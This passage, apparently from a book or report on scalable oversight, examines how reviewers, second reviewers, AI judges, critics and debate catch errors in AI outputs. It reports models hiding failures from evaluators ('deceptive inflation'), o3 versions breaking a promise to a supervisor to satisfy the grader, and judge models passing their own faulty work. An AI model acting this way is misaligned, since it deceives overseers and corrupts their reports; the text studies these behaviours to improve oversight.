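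Suppose that leaving the computer untouched is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. If the log shows an error, the user knows the installation failed and values the result at −5. If the log is clean, she can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. She thinks there is a 30% chance it hid a failure, so she values the result at 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5. The assistant gains 3.5 points by hiding the error, although the installation failed either way.

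In general, let *G* be the true value of what the model did, and let *G*_obs be the value the evaluator expects after seeing what she can see. Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what she sees, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the model to maximise the average of *G*_obs. The two values are related by

*G*_obs = *G* + overestimate − underestimate

where the overestimate is how far the evaluator rates the work above its true value, and the underestimate is how far she rates it below. In the example, *G* is −5, the overestimate is 3.5 and the underestimate is 0.

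A model that maximises *G*_obs may have a lower average *G* than the model that is really best. If so, its *G*_obs can be as high only if evaluators overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimates "deceptive inflation", which means making bad work look better than it is. They call the smaller underestimates "overjustification" when the model gives up some real value to make good work look good, for instance by filling a log with needless detail.

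The proof applies even to a careful evaluator. It assumes only that she tends to choose, with some randomness, whichever result looks better to her given her beliefs, sensible or not, about the parts she can't see. An evaluator who knew exactly how the model behaves could correct for hidden failures on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic. If the company knows what the evaluator believes about the hidden parts, it can sometimes work out the true values from her choices, but in other cases they remain ambiguous.

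A visible error that the labeler overlooks affects training much as a hidden one does, because neither lowers her rating. Longer time limits or AI-written critiques might help her notice more errors. They would help most with errors that labelers miss more often in some styles than in others, since those are the errors that steer training.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can learn a persuasive style without knowing that someone is grading it, because training reinforces whatever earned approval. Some newer models do reason about their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this reasoning affects the models' behavior. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, saved at different stages of training and given no safety training.

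The researchers changed the model's beliefs about its grader by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

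For an early version, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The team found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or with OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed little when the disagreement didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply following the documents more closely. On some tasks, the increase was small or uncertain.

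The graders in o3's training were automated, so Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether the model had learned which errors people miss. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may not need to discover a labeler's weaknesses by trial and error. Its training data already includes plenty of writing about how people skim long documents and trust a confident tone.

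## Does an independent second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A labeler who skims a long answer may approve an error that a colleague would have caught. Hospitals, airports and software companies often have two people check the same work to catch such errors. In the simplest version, both judge the same output, and neither is assigned to argue against it. How much the second person adds depends largely on whether the two tend to miss the same errors.

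### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss *m*², so two people who each miss 30% would let only 9% through. If their misses are correlated,

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation. It is 0 if one person's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. With an *m* of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. The second reviewer then misses 65% of the errors that got past the first, although she misses only 30% of errors overall.

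A second reviewer also adds false alarms. The table shows what happens when two people as good as Grader A from the earlier examples check every output and the company rejects anything either of them flags, assuming their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

| Reviewers | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Two reviewers, ρ = 0 | 91% | 19% | 2.2 |
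| Two reviewers, ρ = 0.5 | 80.5% | 14.5% | 1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair is hardly better than A at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. The pair catches more flawed outputs mostly because it rejects more readily, which A could have done alone.

Two reviewers who never meet can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 13%. If their misses were uncorrelated, the average would be 9%, so the correlation (ρ) is about 0.19.

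Other reasons two reviewers miss the same error are easier for a company to change. Two developers on the same team may both hope their model does well, although hiding which model wrote each output can weaken the effect of that hope. Two reviewers with the same checklist will both pay less attention to errors not on it. They may also rely on the same faulty tool. If a second engineer at Sakana had rerun the evaluation software, it would have accepted the same false speedups. A reviewer who sees the first verdict may also just follow it.

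### When someone else is also checking

A second check can also make both reviewers less careful, because people may put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. This is called social loafing. In classic experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope and clapped more quietly in a group than alone.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) looked for social loafing in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty-six people did two tasks alone while monitoring an automated system that diagnosed problems. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses against the raw data. Half of them believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

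People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for those with a partner. Pairs together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as many as people working alone, and had independently chosen which ones to check, they would have covered about 137. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort, not missed errors. With so few pairs, it could also have failed to detect a modest advantage for pairs.

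A later study, Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. It found that people who shared the monitoring caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and that pairs together did no better than one person. But when those sharing the work expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs had an advantage.

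Loafing is most likely to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer when each reviewer would be very good alone. Someone who catches 89% of errors alone would catch about 67% after a 25% drop, and two such people, if they err independently, would together catch 89%, the same as one person working alone. Someone who catches 70% alone would drop to 52.5%, but a pair would still catch 77%.

The effect of feedback suggests that part of the problem is that nobody can tell who missed what. A joint signature doesn't show this, but a company can record each reviewer's verdict separately, plant errors, and tell each reviewer what share of them she missed.

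### Seeing the first verdict

In those experiments, partners worked at the same time. Reviewers of AI outputs more often work one after the other, so the company has to decide whether the second reviewer should see what the first found.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested pairs of reviewers on a quality-control task that they did alongside two other tasks. When the second reviewer could not see the first one's verdicts, neither reviewer put in less effort. Second reviewers who could see the verdicts, which were almost always right, checked much less and missed more defects. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone, whether or not the second reviewer could see the verdicts.

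*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) repeated the comparison without the extra tasks. People searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E that appeared in a tenth of them. They uncovered the images bit by bit with the mouse, under slight time pressure.

People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs whose partners could not see each other's marks found 71%. Two independent people who each found 40% would together have found about 64%. The pairs did better than that because each partner found slightly more than the people working alone, a difference that could have been chance. Given how many each partner found, complete independence would have produced about 73%, so their misses were almost uncorrelated.

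This is a favourable case for a second reviewer. Every target was visible to anyone who uncovered it and looked carefully, and people probably missed many of them because they were hurrying, which leads different people to miss different targets. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over the whole experiment. They spent about twice as long on each image combined, and nobody tested whether one person with twice the time would have done as well.

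In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were actually scripted to show every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, they found 34% of the targets, about the same as people working alone (36%). They raised far fewer false alarms, so seeing the marks may have made them demand more evidence before adding marks of their own.

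These results are less worrying than those from 2022, perhaps because people had only one task to do. In the most relevant study for text, which Cymek describes, people checked a document for errors after someone else had already checked it. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

### After a robot has checked

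The first reviewer may also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to inspect images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot found all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the images, then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter.

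Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot. But both groups uncovered about the same share of each board and spent about the same time on it. The researchers describe this as looking without seeing, like the radiologists whose eyes passed over the gorilla. A company checking that reviewers opened every page and spent enough time on it would not have noticed the difference.

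The researchers interpret the gap as possible social loafing, but the low-prevalence effect alone could have made the students who worked after the robot miss more. They saw 240 images without a single *unmarked* defect, so the defects they had to find had become extremely rare, while students working alone met defects throughout the experiment. The size of the gap is also uncertain because it is based on five defects per student.

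The same thing can happen when a company sends a second reviewer only the outputs that the first one approved. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error and the first reviewer catches 84% of those. Fewer than 2% of the outputs she approves will contain an error. Based on the baggage-screening figures from 2005, the second reviewer might miss close to 30% of the remaining errors, instead of the 16% she would miss if she saw every output. Sending her some of the rejected outputs too, without saying which they are, would make errors more common in what she reviews, but it would take more of her time.

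### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second reviewers for decades. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer errors, or about one fewer for every 1,160 medications. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

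If a second nurse missed 30% of errors independently of the first, errors should have fallen by 70%. The smaller reduction could mean that both nurses miss the same errors, or that the second check is often careless. But some mistakes happen after the check, such as giving the drug to the wrong patient, and even a careful check couldn't prevent those.

Later research has not settled whether a second check works. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with a single check. Only three of the studies reviewed were of good quality. One found a significant benefit, one found none, and the third measured only how often nurses double-checked.

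Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses carried out the required double check for anywhere from about 50% to almost 100% of doses, depending on the hospital. They skipped it when they were interrupted, could not find a second nurse or thought the risk was low. Even a completed check is often not independent, because one nurse may tell the other what she expects the dose to be, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Most studies compared hospitals' procedures without establishing what the nurses did, so if a study found little benefit from double-checking, the reason may be that the nurses hardly did it.

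In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024) examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. Nurses had left out at least one dose for 4% of the prescriptions they double-checked and 14% of those they did not. The researchers describe this as preventing 30% of omissions, but a fall from 14% to 4% is a reduction of about 70%. Double-checking may not have caused the difference, since a nurse on a hectic shift might skip both the check and the dose.

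Nurses have great confidence in double-checking. Of 274 cancer nurses whom Schwappach and colleagues surveyed, 86% agreed that a second person can catch an individual's errors, though 45% also agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check. Only 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said some of their colleagues did. Reviewers of AI outputs may be no better at noticing when they rely too much on another reviewer, so a company should measure this instead of asking them.

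### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast-cancer screening seems better suited to a second reviewer. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Each has to search the whole image and record a verdict, whereas a nurse can nod at a label her colleague holds up. Cancers that appear later can also show what the radiologists missed.

The results from cancer screening are mixed. Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, one found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. In one comparison, second readers who could not see the first reader's findings did slightly better than those who could, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. Only about three to five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, so even a large study contains few cases that a second reader could catch after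 the first missed them.

A second reader with different weaknesses, such as software, might help more than another radiologist. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, software rated the risk in each mammogram. Two radiologists read the images with the highest ratings and one read the rest. This method found more cancers than ordinary double reading and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. But the radiologists could see the software's ratings, so the software was not an independent reviewer. The trial also changed which images received a second human reading, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the software catching what people missed.

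### Is a second AI model independent?

Companies increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, often by having several models vote. Models don't get tired or leave the work to a colleague, as human reviewers can. But models from different companies are trained in similar ways on much of the same text, so they may miss the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

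Two students who get the same question wrong will often choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But this kind of agreement makes a model a less reliable reviewer. When one model grades another by comparing its answers with its own, it marks every wrong answer they share as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used in this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

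A majority vote among models cannot remove errors that most of them make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

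Researchers often summarise a panel by its effective number of reviewers,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent reviewers. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly *more* alike.

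Human reviewers seemed more independent than the models. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent reviewers, depending on the dataset. The estimate came from a simulation based on 100 people's answers to each question, and it treated those people as interchangeable. The majority answer among the same 100 people also counted as the correct one, so a model's "error" on an ambiguous sentence might be a reasonable reading. But the models were no more independent on a test with definite answers.

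Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The table shows the results for 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
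| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models each rarely erred, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would have. Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent reviewers and made the vote slightly more accurate, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the three strongest models alone. Independence helps only when reviewers are also skilled, since a reviewer who guesses at random is independent but adds no information about where the errors are.

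Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the correlation among the best models' errors. If three judges each err independently on 5% of pairs, but the key marks the wrong answer as correct on 3% of pairs, all three will usually be marked wrong together on that 3%. This alone produces a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the answer key hardly changed the correlation, but they report that test for the panel of weaker models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

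### Do models favour their own work?

The model that wrote an output is probably its least independent reviewer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met specific requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. A computer could check whether each requirement was met, so the right answer didn't depend on taste.

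On the software tests, most models were more likely to pass a failed output if it was their own. GPT-5 had the most extreme ratio, wrongly passing its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the bias was clear for only two of the 12 models. A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

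A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write a faulty program and may then approve it because of the same misunderstanding, just as an author who believes that "definately" is correct will leave it in when proofreading. A model's approval of its own faulty program therefore need not mean that it recognises its own work and favours it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They took questions that a model had got wrong and compared how often it voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the question was too hard for the model, it should favour both equally. When they applied this test to earlier experiments, only 51% of the findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. For example, a small Llama model had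 voted for its own inferior answers about a third of the time on one reading test, but it voted for other models' inferior answers slightly more often.

Much of the apparent favouritism therefore probably comes from models finding the questions hard. A company choosing a reviewer still needs one that will catch the errors, whatever their cause. If a model approves its own errors because it can't recognise them, asking it to be impartial will not help, and another model that finds the same questions hard will approve many of them too. A reviewer with a different source of information, such as a program that runs the code or a person with the original document, is more likely to catch them.

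### What agreement can hide

A second reviewer helps most if she reaches her own verdict before seeing the first one, knows someone will measure her performance, and uses a different method from the first reviewer. One person could recalculate the figures in a summary while the other compares its claims with the source. Each should be skilled enough to find errors alone. The company also needs a rule for settling disagreements. If a manager who hopes for a launch decides every dispute, the second reviewer's objections may have little effect.

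When both reviewers approve an output, the company may trust it too much, because the reviewers may have missed the same flaw. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed and both reviewers are as good as Grader A. After one approval, the chance that an output is flawed falls to 3.6%. After two, it falls to 1.2% if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only to 2.5% if the correlation is 0.5. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

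A high rate of agreement can be a sign of poor reviewing, since two people who approve everything unread will always agree. If a company pays labelers according to how often they agree, it gives them a reason to guess each other's answers and to keep quiet about errors they expect the other to miss.

Correlated misses can also lead reviewers to underestimate how many errors remain. Software engineers sometimes estimate this with a method that biologists developed for counting animals. If two reviewers each find 70 faults in a program and 49 of them are the same, the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 49, or 100. They have found 91 between them, so about nine should be left. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If the program has 100 faults and each reviewer still finds 70, but the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they will have about 60 faults in common. The formula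 then gives a total of about 82. The reviewers have found 80 or 81, so they will conclude that only one or two faults remain, when there are about 20.

Planted errors avoid this problem. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted errors, and 20 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. For errors of that kind, a second review would cut misses from 30% to 20%. The company can then test whether giving one reviewer twice as long, or using a different method of checking, would cut misses further for the same money.

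## Does a reviewer whose job is to find faults do better?

Two reviewers may miss the same error because both hope or expect that the output is right. A company can try to avoid this by asking the second reviewer to find reasons to reject it. She then succeeds by finding a fault, so she hopes there is one, and she will probably search differently. A reviewer who assumes that a program works may run it once on ordinary data, while one who assumes it is broken will try an empty file or a negative number. In the card puzzle about early deaths, students who had reason to dislike a claim were much better at testing it.

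A reviewer whose job is to find faults may just lower her threshold for calling something a fault, without getting better at recognizing real ones, since a determined critic can complain about almost any output. The number of faults she finds therefore means little unless we also count how many of her complaints are false.

### Checking the objections

A fault-finder has to say what is wrong, so someone else can check the objection. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of flawed outputs and 40% of sound ones, and a judge then decides whether each objection is valid. If the objections are easy to check, such as a wrong percentage, the judge might accept 95% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. If they are hard to check, the judge might accept 80% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. The table assumes that every objection to a flawed output is valid.

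| Who decides | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic alone | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.51 |
| A judge who can easily check the objections | 85.5% | 4% | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| A judge who can hardly check them | 72% | 24% | 1.3 | 0.06 |

On her own, this critic is less skilled than Grader A from the earlier examples, whose d′ was 1.8. She becomes very useful when a judge can check her objections, even though many of them are wrong. If the judge can't check them, the result is worse than if the critic had decided alone.

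Pay also affects how readily a critic objects. If a company pays her one unit for each confirmed fault and deducts *k* units for each false one, she gains by reporting a fault whenever her probability that it is real exceeds

*k* / (1 + *k*)

If the deduction equals the payment, she should report any fault she thinks is more likely than not to be real. If it is a quarter of the payment, she should report any fault she thinks has more than a 20% chance of being real. With no deduction, she should report every doubt she has.

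### Sincere and assigned dissent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against a proposal. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared this with real disagreement. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw arguments that supposedly came from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high award. Some participants believed this person meant it, while others saw the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

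*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) cites an earlier comparison of the two, in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent did better than a devil's advocate, even one who was known to hold the assigned view. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

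These experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it, not whether the dissenter finds more errors. They report no miss rate or false-alarm rate. A reviewer's sincerity should matter little when she points out that 12 of 40 patients is 30%, since anyone can do the division. It may matter more when she says a summary makes a weak result sound strong, because the developer can dismiss that as something she is paid to say.

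A company could therefore give the review to somebody who already doubts the output. It could also have an assigned critic list every possible objection and then ask her which ones she believes. An AI model told to criticise an answer is always a devil's advocate, so its objections may need stronger evidence to be taken seriously.

### Early experiments with AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in short summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique noted that the kingdom was in a video game. Labelers who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone, and they found the planted flaws in deliberately misleading summaries about 50% more often.

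Most of the flaws that assisted labelers reported came from the model. For every ten flaws that labelers found working alone, those with help reported about 15, roughly ten from the model and five of their own. The assisted labelers may have searched less, or the model may have listed flaws they would have found anyway.

A count of reported flaws can't show how many were real. The model had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, so it was bound to produce some poor objections. Labelers could reject these, but the 50% figure doesn't show how well they did so. The result for misleading summaries is stronger evidence because those flaws were known to exist, but it doesn't measure false alarms either.

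Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. They paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They asked for bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which should have made the test harder for the models. Other programmers then reviewed the code, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

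The human reviewers made fewer comments. Some didn't know the software libraries involved, which explains part of their disadvantage and means that some of the bugs they missed weren't obvious to them. On code with naturally occurring errors, people who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the AI's 63% of the time.

The critic also invented many more bugs than the human reviewers and raised more trivial complaints. Models that invented more bugs were also more likely to catch real ones, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they objected. The researchers could adjust this directly. They had the model generate 28 possible critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

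quality score + *w* × number of comments

where another model supplied the quality score. Raising *w* favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false claims.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were true, so its training did more than make it readier to object. Reviewers who started from the AI's comments often deleted some of them. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone but contained more invented bugs, though fewer than the AI's. For a given rate of false claims, these teams were also more thorough than the AI alone, so the people had some ability to tell its good objections from its bad ones.

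### Errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated as flawless. When the critic objected, another person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

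The 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, while the 6% comes from a separate check without that selection, so we can't conclude that the critic quadrupled the number of errors found. If the critic objected to a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that a second person found without help. The critic would still have saved work by showing people which answers to check. In the other 76% of cases, reviewers didn't confirm a serious problem, so the critic's objections were either minor or wrong.

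### Climate answers

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2024), Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues tested AI critiques with raters who had a relevant education. The raters judged short AI answers to questions about climate change. GPT-4 commented on eight aspects of each answer, including accuracy and tone, and quoted Wikipedia when disagreeing with the content.

To check whether the comments helped people find real problems, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with a known fault. A majority of three raters caught 23 of the faults (77%) with the AI's help and 18 (60%) without it. This difference could be due to chance.

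We also can't tell from these two percentages whether the raters became more skilled. Suppose unaided raters wrongly flagged 10% of sound answers, which would give them a d′ of about 1.5. If the AI's comments raised that rate to 21%, their d′ would be the same, and they would have caught more faults only because they were more willing to object. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have convinced raters of problems that didn't exist.

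Raters who called the comments unhelpful gave the answers higher marks. The researchers took this as some reassurance that raters didn't follow the AI blindly, but a rater who already liked an answer would also be likely to call criticism of it unhelpful.

### What should the AI show the rater?

An AI assistant can also supply evidence and leave the verdict to the rater, rather than argue against an output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared several kinds of help for raters judging whether individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They compared the raters' judgments with those of people specially trained in fact-checking.

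They also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

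The main experiment used those 280 sentences. The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table shows how often raters in five of the groups were right. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
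|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence score. Compared with raters who had no help, they did much better on sentences the AI got right but worse on sentences it got wrong. Seeing the verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. On-screen warnings that the AI might be wrong didn't prevent the overreliance.

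The quotes were the only kind of help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. A rater could read a quote and draw her own conclusion, even if the AI had drawn the wrong one. With only search results, she had to find the useful passages herself. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored these results, but people who saw only search results spent the longest on each sentence, so they may have read a lot without finding what they needed.

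The two opposing fact-checks worked like a very short debate. They didn't lead raters to rely too much on the AI, but they also didn't help when the AI was right. Accuracy was slightly lower than without help, though that difference could easily be chance. Raters had to read twice as much as with the next longest kind of help, and many may have given up. The model also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

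Some raters could earn an extra hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus improved unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much. The bonus gave these raters a reason to want the right answer, so hope is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes.

The benefit of the quotes may not last. In a later round, raters had more practice and, without help, were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 sentences. The quotes no longer made a reliable difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The accuracy figures combine misses with false alarms, so they can't show whether the quotes mainly helped raters reject false sentences or accept true ones.

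Accuracy was highest when the researchers divided the work, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of raters who had quotes elsewhere. Accuracy on all the sentences was then 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters worked without quotes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers had also chosen the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which may make both figures slightly too high.

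### How a debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two models debate in front of a judge, as a method of scalable oversight. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, a model's best strategy for winning would usually be to tell the truth.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested a version with human debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not.

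1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one of them correct, and writes down how likely she thinks each one is.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for one answer without seeing the other's. They can include short quotes from the story, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn.
4. After each round, the judge updates her probabilities and decides whether to continue.

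At the end, the judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.15 before the deduction, and one who gives it only 10% scores −3.32. She therefore does best by stating her real probabilities. Another round costs 0.05 points, which is about what she gains if her probability for the correct answer rises from 80% to 83%. Each debater's score depends in the same way on the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer.

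The researchers used a single adviser, whom they called a consultant, as the comparison. The adviser argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random, while the judge asked questions. The judge knew that the adviser would therefore argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Debates with human judges

The 19 participants, most of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter. The researchers added the single-adviser sessions several months after the debates began, so differences in practice or participants could explain part of the gap.

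A dishonest adviser could leave out the evidence against his answer, and in about half of the mistaken judgments the judge had failed to get key evidence out of him. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but in 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. Pointing out an error may not be enough if the person who has to act on it isn't paying attention. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

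Debates between copies of GPT-4 gave no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% when GPT-4 was a single adviser. GPT-4 used fewer quotes than the human debaters and often repeated them. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges easily caught it when it was the only adviser.

Stronger AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. The study used similar stories. One model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't change their accuracy.

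The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were in tests with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. In a debate, a better argument for the wrong answer may get a better rebuttal. This difference may help explain why training made models more misleading in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where people read an argument for only one answer.

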